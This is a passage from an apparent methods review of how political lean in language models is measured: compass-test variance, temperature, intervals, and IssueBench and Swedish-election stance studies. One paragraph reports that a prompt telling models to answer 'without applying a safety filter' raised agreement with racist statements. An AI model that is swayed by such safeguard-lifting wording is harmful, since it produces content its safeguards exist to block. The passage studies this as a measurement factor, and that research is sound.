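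Further experiments could separate these causes. Researchers could translate the Turkish statements literally back into English and give them to the model. If the English score moved toward the Turkish one, the translation would be responsible, and if it did not change, the cause would be how the model handles Turkish. Several independent translations of each statement would show how much one translator's choices matter, and reversed statements in Turkish would show whether the model tends to agree with any statement it is given. Bilingual people could also answer both versions, which would show whether the Turkish test shifts human scores as well. Repeating Weeber and colleagues' experiment with Turkish training data would show whether political changes transfer from Turkish to English as easily as they transfer from English to other languages.

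## Separating the sources of variation and reporting an interval

Wording, answer format and language can each change a model's political score. Experiments that vary one of them at a time can't show which matters most, or how much the score would change if all three varied together. Debevc and colleagues therefore varied them all at once. They tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and four of Alibaba's Qwen 3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion). They ran the PCT on each model at three levels of precision, storing the model's internal numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits saves memory but could change the answers.

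The team also gave the models the test under six role conditions: no role, centrist, and supporter of each of the four quadrants. They drew 300 prompt configurations for every combination of model, precision and role condition, which gave 5,400 tests per model and 43,200 in total.

### Choosing 300 ways of asking

| Part of the prompt | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Language | 14 |
| Introductory text, such as a disclaimer about the test | 6, including none |
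| Wording of the instruction | 5 |
| Question first or options first | 2 |
| Type of answer key (A, a, 1 or 0 for the first option) | 4 |
| Order of the labels and keys | 4 |
| Description of the role, if there is one | 10 |

There are 13,440 possible combinations without a role and 134,400 with one. To cover them with only 300, the team used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a small sample evenly over the options for each part of the prompt. For example, if four tests have to cover four languages and four instructions, the method uses each language and each instruction once and pairs them at random. A purely random draw could easily use German twice and leave out Turkish. In a sample of 300, each language comes up about 21 times, each instruction about 60 times and each type of answer key about 75 times.

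This works well for estimating the average effect of each part of the prompt, but not the effects of particular combinations. Language, instruction and answer key alone can combine in 280 ways, so most of these combinations will occur once or not at all. For example, an instruction that shifted scores only in Persian could go unnoticed.

### Variation within a prompt and between prompts

A model's score can vary because the software samples different answers from the same probabilities, or because the probabilities themselves change with the prompt. The law of total variance adds the two:

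$$\operatorname{Var}(C) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\left[\operatorname{Var}(C \mid s)\right]}_{\text{response entropy}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_s\left(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\right)}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

Here C is the score on one axis and s is a prompt configuration. Response entropy is the variance due to the model's answer probabilities when the prompt is fixed, averaged over all prompts. Despite its name, it is not the entropy of information theory. Prompt sensitivity is the variance of the model's average score across prompts.

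In the earlier invented example, a model gives the four answers to the globalisation statement probabilities of 5%, 15%, 50% and 30%. With the same invented weights, the statement's contribution to the economic score has a variance of about 0.11. If all 18 economic statements had this variance and the software sampled each answer independently, the variances would add up to 1.9, a standard deviation of 1.4 points, even if the prompt never changed. If the average score also had a standard deviation of 0.8 across prompts, the total variance would be 1.9 + 0.64, or about 2.5, and the total standard deviation about 1.6.

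In the real data, the economic axis had more response entropy than the social axis, as expected from its few heavily weighted statements. But the economic axis also had less prompt sensitivity that the known parts of the prompt don't explain, so the total variance was similar on both axes.

Running the same prompt many times, or reading the probabilities directly as Debevc and colleagues did, removes response entropy from the average but not prompt sensitivity. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated data in which language models grade students' writing. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt have a reliability of about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The reliability of a single rating drops to 0.74 when differences between acceptable prompts and between models also count as error. Five runs of the same prompt raise it to 0.78, while one run of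 each of four prompts raises it to 0.84. The exact figures depend on the variances Kishore chose for the simulation.

### How much each part of the prompt matters

Debevc and colleagues divided up prompt sensitivity using analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation in a set of scores is associated with each factor. They expressed each factor's effect as a standard deviation in compass points. Language had one of the largest effects, often about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Instruction wording, answer keys, option order and the description of the role also had noticeable effects, while precision generally mattered least. An effect of 0.8 points is a little under a third the size of Gemma 3 12B's default economic score of -2.73.

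Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian shifted scores about as much as French and German did, so less widely used languages did not consistently cause larger shifts. The roles also stayed distinct in every language, with a model in a libertarian-left role scoring closer to that quadrant than to the opposite one. Debevc and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represent political positions in much the same way across languages, and that the translation and the language shift the scores slightly.

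Nearly all of these effects are statistically significant, but with 5,400 tests per model, even an effect too small to matter can be significant. For the seven models above one billion parameters, the largest p-value for option order was 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which makes chance an implausible explanation but doesn't measure how large the effect is.

#### A second decomposition

Kamal and colleagues also used analysis of variance on the PCT, with smaller models and fewer factors. They combined the ten instruction wordings that Röttger and colleagues had written with two values each of three generation settings: the temperature, how many of the most likely word fragments the software may choose from, and how many candidate answers it develops in parallel. That gives 80 tests for each model before any further training.

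The first two settings had no significant effect on any model. The third affected Falcon on both axes. The published table also shows an effect on Llama 3 on the social axis, although the text mentions only Falcon. Wording had stronger effects. The table gives the F-statistic, which compares the variation between wordings with the variation within each wording. It would be around 1 if wording made no difference.

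| Model | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 102 | 818 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 1.76 (not significant) |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4 | 1.53 (not significant) |
| Falcon 3 7B | 3.40 | 1.53 (not significant) |

The social results for Falcon and Mistral are identical down to the p-value, so one of them may be a copying error. The lack of significance also doesn't show that wording has no effect on these models' social scores. When Kamal and colleagues added the versions with further training, which gave them up to 720 tests per model, wording had a significant effect on the social axis for all four models.

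An F-statistic compares the variation between wordings with the variation within each wording, so it doesn't measure how many points a score moved. Since the generation settings barely mattered, the eight tests of each wording were nearly repeats, and their scores varied very little. A modest difference between wordings can therefore produce an enormous F. The study supports the conclusion that wording matters more than generation settings, but Debevc and colleagues' standard deviations are more useful for estimating a score's uncertainty.

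#### The same question in free text

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of variation in longer texts. They asked 11 models to write about 14 topics in 16 languages, using ten prompts that argued for a position, ten that argued against it and ten that were neutral. For each combination of model, language and topic, they trained a small statistical classifier to distinguish texts for the position from texts against it. They then used the classifier to place the neutral texts between the two sides, which shows whether supposedly neutral writing is closer to one of them.

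About 88% of the variance was between texts by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. Of the remaining 12%, language and its combinations with topic accounted for 62%, topic for 26%, and everything related to the choice of model for 12%. Most of the effect of language depended on the topic. Language alone explained 1% of the total variance, while its combination with topic explained 6.4%. A researcher therefore can't correct the scores of Turkish or Thai texts by adding a fixed amount to each.

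Amayuelas and colleagues attribute the 88% to the wording of the prompts. That is probably too simple, because the ten prompts also asked for different genres and aspects of a topic, such as the cost or quality of healthcare. The classifier also adds noise, since its scores for single texts correlated at only about 0.34 with human ratings. Averages over many texts are much more reliable. When the team split each set of ten texts in half, the two halves correlated at 0.40 for a single combination of model, language and topic, while the estimated reliability of the averages over all 11 models was 0.93.

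All the models received the same translated phrases, so part of the language effect could come from the translation. The team compared the language effect with the effect of swapping near-synonyms, such as "about" and "regarding", within a language. After correcting for noise, they found that changing a synonym moved the score by 0.16 units and changing the language moved it by 0.28. To explain the whole language effect, a different translator's choices would have to move the score considerably more than changing a synonym does.

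### Why temperature zero hides uncertainty

Many studies set the temperature to zero, which removes response entropy from the results but can increase prompt sensitivity by the same amount.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through the arithmetic for a set of true-or-false questions, and the same arithmetic applies to one political statement in many wordings. Suppose "agree" counts as 1 and "disagree" as 0, and a model's probability of agreeing is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the wordings. At a temperature of zero, the model always agrees when that probability is above 50% and never agrees otherwise.

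| Temperature | Variance within a wording | Variance between wordings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The total is the same in both rows. A researcher who uses one wording at temperature zero sees no variation, even though the variance between wordings has tripled.

Temperature zero can also exaggerate a lean. In Miller's second example, the probabilities range evenly from one third to 1, with an average of two thirds. Three quarters of them are above 50%, so the model agrees 75% of the time at temperature zero. If agreeing is the left-wing answer, the gap between left-wing and right-wing answers grows from 33 to 50 percentage points without any change in the model.

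Debevc and colleagues found this trade-off when they recalculated the scores of their four largest models at temperatures from 0 to 2. As the temperature fell, response entropy shrank and prompt sensitivity grew, while the total variation stayed roughly the same. The change was large for the Qwen models and small for the Gemma models, which were already very confident at higher temperatures. This is compatible with Kamal and colleagues' finding that temperature doesn't matter, because they tested whether temperature changed the average score and assumed that it didn't alter the effect of the prompt.

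The trade-off also applies to the ten-wording experiment by Röttger and colleagues, who set the temperature to zero. Some of the three-point movement they found may be uncertainty that would have appeared as variation between repeats at a higher temperature. Their result still describes what a user would see at temperature zero.

Setting the temperature to zero does not always remove much of the variation. When Amayuelas and colleagues regenerated the neutral texts of five models at temperature zero, the share of the variance within each combination of model, language and topic fell only from 87.3% to 86.8%. Each text came from a different prompt, so most of this variation did not depend on random sampling.

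Debevc and colleagues recommend a temperature of 1, partly because they say it shows the differences between political roles most clearly. But in their results, those differences shrink steadily as the temperature rises, so a lower temperature would show them more clearly. A stronger reason to use 1 is that it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

### Letting the model write or reason first

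Reading the probabilities of four answer keys is quick, but people don't use chatbots that way. Debevc and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in English only, in which the model first wrote an answer in its own words and then chose the option that best matched it. When the written answer stated a clear position, the chosen option agreed with it 95% of the time, though only 75% for the smallest Gemma model. This experiment took about 672 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip), compared with 40 for the multilingual experiment.

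The Qwen models can also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The team ran them with this mode on and off and compared results for the same prompt configurations, for each of the four models in each of the six roles. The ratios below are medians over these 24 comparisons.

| Measure of spread | Reasoning on, relative to off | Comparisons in which it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered on the compass | 0.51 | 24 of 24 |
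| Standard deviation, social axis | 0.56 | 24 of 24 |
| Standard deviation, economic axis | 0.85 | 16 of 24 |

Reasoning roughly halved the area the scores were spread over, mostly by making the social scores more consistent. It also moved the economic score 0.33 points to the left on average, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.56. The average social score moved 0.20 points in the libertarian direction, but the interval included zero and one of the four models moved the other way.

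The results with reasoning had a smaller spread, which normally suggests a more precise measurement, but their average also moved. They may therefore be a precise estimate of a different quantity, how the model answers after it has reasoned. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the temperature and other settings differed. The team followed the developer's recommendations in using a temperature of 0.6 with reasoning and 0.7 without.

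The comparison between chat and multiple choice is much less certain, because only 12 prompt configurations per model matched exactly between the two experiments. In these, models scored 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian in ordinary chat than in multiple choice, but the intervals that allow for differences between models included zero. With reasoning, the gaps were 1.91 and 1.54 points. If those gaps hold up in a larger sample, switching from multiple choice to reasoned answers would change scores more than switching languages.

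### From a spread to an interval

A study with many scores can report their average with an interval. In an invented example, a researcher runs a model 300 times, spread evenly over 14 languages, and gets an average economic score of -2.7 with a total standard deviation of 1.2.

The standard error measures the uncertainty of the average. If the 300 runs were independent, it would be

$$SE = \frac{1.2}{\sqrt{300}} \approx 0.07$$

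But runs in the same language aren't independent. If the Turkish translation makes one statement harsher, it does so in all of the roughly 21 Turkish runs. Suppose the average scores of the languages have a standard deviation of 0.6. That accounts for 0.36 of the total variance of 1.44 and leaves 1.08 for variation within languages. The researcher has 300 runs to average out the variation within languages, but only 14 languages to average out the variation between them:

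$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.36}{14} + \frac{1.08}{300}} \approx 0.17$$

| What the range describes | Standard error or deviation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| The average, if all runs were independent | 0.07 | -2.84 to -2.56 |
| The average, allowing for languages | 0.17 | -3.04 to -2.36 |
| Single runs | 1.2 | -5.1 to -0.3 |

The first two ranges show where the average is likely to be, and the third shows where one more run would probably score. A study could estimate the model's average to within about a third of a point, while a user who ran the test once might get a score near the centre or one twice as far left as the average. In this example, only about one run in 100 would fall to the right of zero, so a single run would reliably show the direction of the lean but not its size.

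More runs in the same languages would hardly reduce the standard error. With 3,000 runs, it would still be 0.16, because the part that comes from differences between languages doesn't shrink. Fourteen languages also give only a rough estimate of how much languages differ. If the observed standard deviation is 0.6, the true one could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 1.0. A careful researcher would therefore widen the interval slightly, to about -3.07 to -2.33.

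Errors of this size are common in practice. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in tests of language models on safety and ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that allowed for variation from prompts and other choices, compared with about 60% in the invented example. Messing also simulated studies of increasing size in which language models judged which of two chatbot answers people preferred. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around the result of a single way of asking.

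The right standard error depends on the claim. If the claim is about the model's average in these 14 languages only, differences between the languages are not a source of error, and the standard error is about 0.06. The larger figure of 0.17 is for a claim about languages in general, and is calculated as if the 14 were a random sample of them. No PCT study has such a sample, because researchers usually choose languages that have an official translation or that the models handle well. A study can avoid the problem by reporting each language separately as well as the average.

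### Which prompts belong in the average

An average over prompts also depends on which prompts the researcher includes. Kishore warns that nearly identical paraphrases hide how much the wording matters, while a paraphrase that changes what the question measures makes the model look less stable than it is. Kishore recommends using six to ten versions that differ only in features that shouldn't affect the answer, and having two experts confirm in advance that the versions are equivalent.

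One unsuitable prompt can greatly increase the share of variance attributed to prompts. Messing tested models on multiple-choice exam questions with several prompts, one of which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many of the replies to that prompt were so long that the software cut them off. Without that prompt, differences between prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. If Messing had kept it and marked the cut-off replies as wrong, the figure would have been 70%.

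Researchers have not agreed on what may vary. Kishore would include different output formats, but Messing would keep the answer format and the amount of reasoning fixed and treat changes to either as separate experiments. Messing's rule seems better for political tests because reasoning changed both the average and the spread for the Qwen models, so an average over runs with and without reasoning would describe neither condition.

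It is debatable whether one of the introductory texts in Debevc and colleagues' sample should count toward a model's average. It told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". This instruction, mentioned earlier, made models more willing to agree. In the chat experiment, it raised the social score by 0.59 to 3.12 points, depending on the model. On the test's four-step scale, agreement with a statement about racial superiority rose by 1.32 steps on average, and agreement with the statement on astrology by 1.20. The team included the text deliberately to see whether such wording matters, which is a good reason to test it but a weaker reason to include it in the average. If a tenth of the prompts contained it, the average social score would rise by 0.06 to 0.31 points.

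Even suitable prompts have to be weighted. Latin hypercube sampling gives every language the same weight, so Slovenian counts as much as English. This suits a study of language effects, but not an estimate of what most users see. Suppose, in the invented example, that the model scores -3.4 in English and averages about -2.65 across the other 13 languages. With equal weights, the overall average is -2.7. If half of all users write in English, the average for users is about -3.0. The difference of 0.3 points is almost twice the standard error of 0.17, and more data would not remove it, because the two averages estimate different quantities.

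### Why more prompts can't make up for too few statements

All these calculations treat the test's statements as fixed. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's performance on the questions in a test from its performance on the wider set of similar questions. For political leanings, this is the difference between a model's score on the PCT and its lean on economic or social issues in general. A study that makes claims about the general lean has to count the choice of statements as another source of uncertainty.

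A simplified version of Messing's formula shows why more prompts don't help with this. For N statements and V prompts, the variance of the average answer is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{statement}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{both}}}{NV}$$

The first term covers differences between statements, the second covers differences between prompts, and the third covers cases where a prompt affects some statements more than others. Using more prompts shrinks the second and third terms but not the first.

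Suppose that answers run from -1 (left) to +1 (right) and the three standard deviations are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4. These numbers are also invented.

| Statements | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10 | 0.148 |
| 18 | 300 | 0.142 |
| 72 | 10 | 0.079 |

Using 30 times as many prompts reduces the standard error by about 4%, while using four times as many statements nearly halves it. On the PCT's scale, an error of 0.14 is roughly 1.4 points, far more than the 0.17 points in the language example. An average over hundreds of prompts can therefore measure a model's answers to 18 economic statements very precisely but its economic views only roughly.

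Translating a statement into more languages doesn't produce new independent statements. Miller describes a mathematics test with 250 problems in ten languages, or 2,500 questions. Treating the questions as independent gave one model's score a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, while grouping the ten versions of each problem raised it to 1.62.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that researchers can observe the noise in a model's answers by asking again, but have to infer the noise that comes from the choice of questions. One way to estimate the latter is to draw 18 statements at random from the 18 economic ones, allowing repeats, recalculate the score, and do this thousands of times. The spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on a few individual statements. Resampling won't correct for a slant that runs through the whole set, because every sample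 comes from the same 18 statements. Detecting such a slant takes statements from another source, such as the World Values Survey items that Faulborn and colleagues used.

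## Stance distributions in writing tasks

Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, but many ask for help with writing, such as an essay on carbon taxes, where the model has no answer options to choose from. To measure political lean in these tasks, researchers ask a model for many texts on one issue and label each text as for, against, balanced or refused. The share of texts with each label gives a stance distribution, such as 50% for, 35% balanced, 13% against and 2% refused. Each issue gets its own distribution, so support for carbon taxes and support for longer prison sentences don't cancel out in a single score.

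### Prompts from real requests

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind, and several of its researchers also worked on the ten-wording experiment. The team began with 1.77 million opening messages from real chatbot conversations. They used GPT-4 to pick out about 32,000 English messages related to politics, grouped similar ones, and turned the groups into 212 issues, such as "the legalization of marijuana".

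About 8,700 of the messages asked for a piece of writing. Four graduate students replaced the topic of each with a placeholder and deleted any words that took a side, but kept the rest, including spelling mistakes. A request for a "positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about", with a gap for any issue. This produced 3,916 different templates. Each issue has a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"), so the full set contains

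$$212 \times 3 \times 3{,}916 = 2{,}490{,}576 \text{ prompts}$$

The team ran 1,000 of the templates on ten models. Eight are from 2024: several sizes of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2, plus GPT-4o-mini. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) published results for these eight in an earlier version of the study. The 2026 version adds DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 mini, which the team tested in July 2025. None of the ten is current, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest, but newer studies have reused the method.

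The first eight models answered every prompt five times, but one response per prompt gave almost the same distributions as five. Likewise, 250 templates gave almost the same distributions as 1,000. This fits the finding by Amayuelas and colleagues that most of the variation in such texts comes from differences between prompts. A study with hundreds of templates therefore loses little by collecting one response to each.

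### How accurate the labels are

There were too many texts (25 million) to label by hand, so a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled them. It chose among "only pro", "mostly pro", "neutral or ambivalent", "mostly con", "only con" and "refusal". Two of the researchers labelled 500 texts by hand to check the model's labels. The model's macro F1 score was 0.77 out of a possible 1. This score is high only if the model finds most of the texts with each label and rarely applies the label wrongly.

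Most of the classifier's errors confused "only" with "mostly". Of the 347 texts that took a side, it put just three on the opposite side. The team had chosen this classifier and its instructions because they did best on those same 500 texts, which could have inflated the score. But it did equally well (0.78) on 900 new texts that the lead author labelled later. The labels are reliable for the direction of a stance but less so for its strength.

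The definition of "neutral" matters more than these errors. A text counts as "mostly pro" only if about 90% of it favours the issue, so a text in which three quarters of the content is supportive can count as neutral. *Templated or fully synthetic?* lowered the threshold to 75% for this reason. A large neutral share under the original definition means only that few texts were overwhelmingly one-sided, and the neutral texts may still favour one side. Stricter scoring also revealed a lean in the replication of the Washington Post test.

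### The 50% rule

Röttger and colleagues say that a model has a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its texts have the same label. With neutral prompts, the ten models had one on 156 to 180 of the 212 issues. These are the 180 for GPT-4o-mini:

| Majority label | Issues |
|---|---|
| Only pro | 12 |
| Mostly pro | 55 |
| Neutral | 69 |
| Mostly con | 20 |
| Only con | 24 |

Clear tendencies include neutral majorities, so the model took a side on only 111 issues, or 52%. Some of those are uncontroversial. The list includes 25 crimes and hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, that most people would want a model to write against.

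The rule can also miss a strong lean. If 40% of a model's texts are "only pro", 40% "mostly pro" and 20% neutral, no label has a majority, although 80% of the texts are favourable. When the team merged "only" with "mostly", more issues had a clear majority, so their finding that models usually have a default position doesn't depend on the number of labels.

A model's default position also affects how well it follows instructions. The more often the models wrote only in favour of an issue by default, the less often they wrote a purely critical text when the prompt called the issue bad (correlation -0.58). A user who opposes the issue may therefore get a more hedged essay.

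### How much two models differ

To compare two models, the team used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For one issue, let p and q be the two models' shares for each label, and let m be the average of the two shares. Then

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum p\log_2\frac{p}{m} + \frac{1}{2}\sum q\log_2\frac{q}{m}$$

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Averaged over the 212 issues, the largest divergence between any two models was just under 0.03. Röttger and colleagues call this an extremely high degree of similarity.

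That description is too strong, because the measure rises slowly when differences are small. Suppose one model writes in favour of an issue 60% of the time and against it 40% of the time, while another does the reverse. Their divergence is only 0.029, even though their majorities are opposite. An average just under 0.03 could come from moderate differences like this on most issues, or from large differences on a few and almost none elsewhere. The two issues with the largest differences were both about Chinese politics, where the Chinese models wrote less critically than the others.

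DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 mini differed most from the other models overall. They were also the only two that the team tested at temperature 0 instead of 1. The comparison of one response with five used texts written at temperature 1, so it doesn't rule out that the lower temperature caused part of the difference.

### Distance from American voters

A stance distribution alone doesn't show which party a model resembles, so Röttger and colleagues compared models with groups of voters using iSideWith, a website where visitors answer yes or no to political questions. Twenty of its questions matched IssueBench issues. On each issue, a voter group's score is the share in favour minus the share against, and a model's score is calculated the same way from the shares of its texts. Scores run from -1 to +1, and the distance between a model and a voter group is the difference between their scores.

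On legalising same-sex marriage, the average stance was +0.96 for Democratic voters, -0.24 for Republican voters and between +0.91 and +0.95 for the models. On the ethics of the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split (-0.04), while the models were clearly opposed (-0.51 to -0.47). Over all 20 issues, the six models' average distance was 0.27 from Democrats (range 0.25 to 0.29) and 0.77 from Republicans (range 0.72 to 0.81). The models were closer to the Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues.

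This is good evidence about the direction of the lean on these 20 issues, but weaker evidence about American politics in general, because the issues are just those that appeared in both sources, and the team notes that they are highly polarising. The website's visitors also choose to take part, so they may not represent either party's voters.

### 148,302 texts for a Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, the newest large study to use the method, covers the Swedish election of September 2026. Researchers in Sweden and Britain took 97 propositions from three voting advice applications and added ten of their own. They translated 77 IssueBench templates into Swedish and again used neutral, positive and negative versions. This produced 24,717 prompts per model, or 148,302 across six models. Each model answered each prompt once, at temperature 0, between July 30 and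 August 12. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the texts.

The table shows how many of the 107 propositions had a majority label when the prompt was neutral:

| Model | Only pro | Mostly pro | Neutral | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 0 | 31 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 0 | 11 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 0 | 43 | 37 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 0 | 22 | 54 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 5 | 77 | 23 |
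| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 0 | 9 | 48 |

GPT's texts were mostly neutral on 77 propositions, far more than any other model's. Small differences between the other models' counts are weaker evidence, because 77 templates is a small sample. If a model's true share for some label were 45%, its measured share would still exceed 50% by chance about one time in five.

No model had a majority against any proposition, even though the list includes both lower taxes and a higher tax on capital. The models could write critical texts, since 97% to 99% of the texts argued against a proposition when the prompt called it a bad idea. The "neutral" wording probably explains the lack of opposing majorities, because it keeps the direction of the proposition. For example, one prompt is "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", and a model that follows this instruction will give reasons to adopt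 it. The neutral condition therefore largely measures how readily a model argues for whatever the prompt contains, so Grok's 50 "only pro" majorities don't indicate a political direction.

#### When a neutral prompt isn't neutral

IssueBench has a milder version of the same problem, because the name of an issue can suggest an answer. For example, one of its neutral issues is "helping the homeless". *Templated or fully synthetic?* tested how much this matters by comparing filled-in templates with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from scratch, using real messages as examples. The prompts covered six topics and asked for writing, information or an opinion. Scores ran from -2 to +2, with zero as neutral.

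On prompts meant to be neutral, GPT-5.4 mini's scores were on average 0.48 points from zero with templates and 0.07 points from zero with the newly written prompts. For writing tasks about climate change, the score was 1.56 points toward urgent action with templates and 0.06 with the new prompts. The climate template used the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which presupposes that a response is needed.

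Human judges also found the new prompts more realistic than the templates. Shown one prompt of each kind, they ranked the real user's message first 39% of the time, the newly written one 36% and the template 25%. But the new prompts may have their own slant, because Claude had to make the neutral ones sound even-handed, which could encourage even-handed replies. The true default probably lies between the two results, and it could be close to zero even on climate change.

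### From 77 texts to one number

To compare models with parties, the Swedish team gave each text between +2 ("only pro") and -2 ("only con") and averaged the points, leaving out refusals. Grok's texts on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender show how this works:

| Label | Texts | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pro | 11 | +2 | +22 |
| Mostly pro | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Neutral | 25 | 0 | 0 |
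| Mostly con | 17 | -1 | -17 |
| Only con | 20 | -2 | -40 |
| Refusal | 3 | | |

The total is -34, and dividing it by the 74 texts that weren't refusals gives -0.459. If the templates were a random sample of writing tasks, the 95% interval would be about -0.76 to -0.16, so Grok's opposition would be unlikely to be an accident of the templates. (The team actually chose templates that seemed suitable for political writing.)

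Grok's average score of -0.459 doesn't show how divided its texts are. A model that wrote 34 mildly critical texts and 40 neutral ones would get the same score, whereas Grok wrote 20 wholly critical texts. By the 50% rule, Grok has no clear tendency here, since its most common label, neutral, covers only a third of the texts.

### Distance from eight parties

The voting advice applications place each party at -2, -1, +1 or +2 on every proposition. On a third legal gender, the Left Party, the Greens and the Centre Party are at +2, the Liberals at -1 and the other four parties at -2. Grok's distance is thus 2.46 from the first three, 0.54 from the Liberals and 1.54 from the rest. For the overall distance between model m and party p, the team averaged these gaps over the 97 propositions with known party positions:

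$$D_{m,p} = \frac{1}{97}\sum_{i=1}^{97}\left|b_{m,i} - p_i\right|$$

Here b is the model's average score on a proposition and p_i is the party's position. The table lists the parties from the most left-wing to the most right-wing:

| Party | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini | Mistral | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Greens | 1.54 | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
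| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.81 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.74 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

All six models are numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but for some the margin is very small. GPT is less than 0.001 closer to them than to the Centre Party, and Grok is about 0.002 closer to them than to the Moderates, the main party of the right.

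Eight parties make 28 pairs, so each model allows 28 comparisons of the form "closer to this party than to that one". At the usual 5% level, one or two would look significant by chance even if no real differences existed. To prevent this, the team used the Holm correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/28, or about 0.0018, the next smallest to be below 0.05/27, and so on, stopping at the first failure. No comparison passed for any model.

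The models may still be closer to some parties than to others. Even Grok's gap of 0.43 between the Left Party and the Moderates failed the test, so the study could easily have missed a medium-sized lean. The result does not support a confident claim that any of these models sides with the Social Democrats, and it leaves open whether they lean left or right.

The distances are hard to interpret because a model that wrote only neutral texts could produce similar ones. It would score zero on every proposition, so its distance from a party would be 1 if the party always answered mildly (-1 or +1) and 2 if the party always answered strongly. Every distance in the table is between 1 and 2. The Social Democrats could therefore come first partly because they give milder answers than other parties. This matters most for GPT, whose texts were often neutral.

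A model's readiness to argue for any proposition also distorts its distances from the parties. If a model scored +0.7 on every proposition and parties always answered +2 or -2, a party that agreed with 60% of the propositions would be 1.86 away from the model, and one that agreed with 50% would be 2.00 away. That gap of 0.14 would not reflect any political leaning in the model, yet it is more than twice the gap between the Social Democrats and the Greens for Claude.

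Some of the data also need further checks. DeepSeek returned 1,720 blank texts, 7% of its total. The team has prepared 540 texts for two people to label independently, but that work isn't finished. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Llama on the 500 English texts from IssueBench (0.82), but nobody has yet published its accuracy on these Swedish texts. Results can depend heavily on the classifier. When Amayuelas and colleagues had three models judge whether texts for and against a position were equally helpful, one rated 86% of the pairs even-handed and another 97%.

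### Why the two countries give different results

The same method showed a clear partisan lean in the United States and none in Sweden. The Swedish team's explanation is that Sweden has higher taxes and a larger welfare state, so a model that looks left-wing beside American parties may look centrist beside Swedish ones. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the lead author says the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics.

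That may well be true, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it. One difference is the party system. American voters fall into two camps that disagree on most of the 20 issues. Sweden's eight parties overlap, and the Social Democrats have moved right on crime and defence. The Social Democrats and the Sweden Democrats take the same position on a third legal gender, so that proposition can't show which of the two parties a model is closer to.

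The choice of issues also affects the average gap. The American comparison covers 20 highly polarising issues, while the Swedish one includes free museum admission, wolf hunting and sick pay for small businesses. If the American gap of 0.50 held on 20 issues and there were no gap on 77 others, the average over all 97 would be 0.10.

The distance measures also differ. IssueBench compares a model with voters, who can be evenly split and score near zero, and it treats "mostly pro" and "only pro" alike. The Swedish study compares a model with official party positions, which are never zero, and counts "only pro" twice as much as "mostly pro". Its scale is also twice as wide. When the Swedish distances are halved to match, no model is more than 0.08 closer to the Social Democrats than to the Moderates, compared with 0.50 for Democrats and Republicans in IssueBench. The gap is therefore smaller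 in the Swedish data, though the directional wording of the prompts may have shrunk it.

The statistical standard was also stricter in Sweden. IssueBench reports the two average distances without a significance test. A simple one asks how often chance would put the models closer to the same party on at least 17 of 20 issues, and the answer is about 0.3% of the time. That would count as significant on its own, but it would miss the 0.18% that the Holm correction demands of the best of 28 comparisons. (A test that also used the size of each gap might give a stronger result.)

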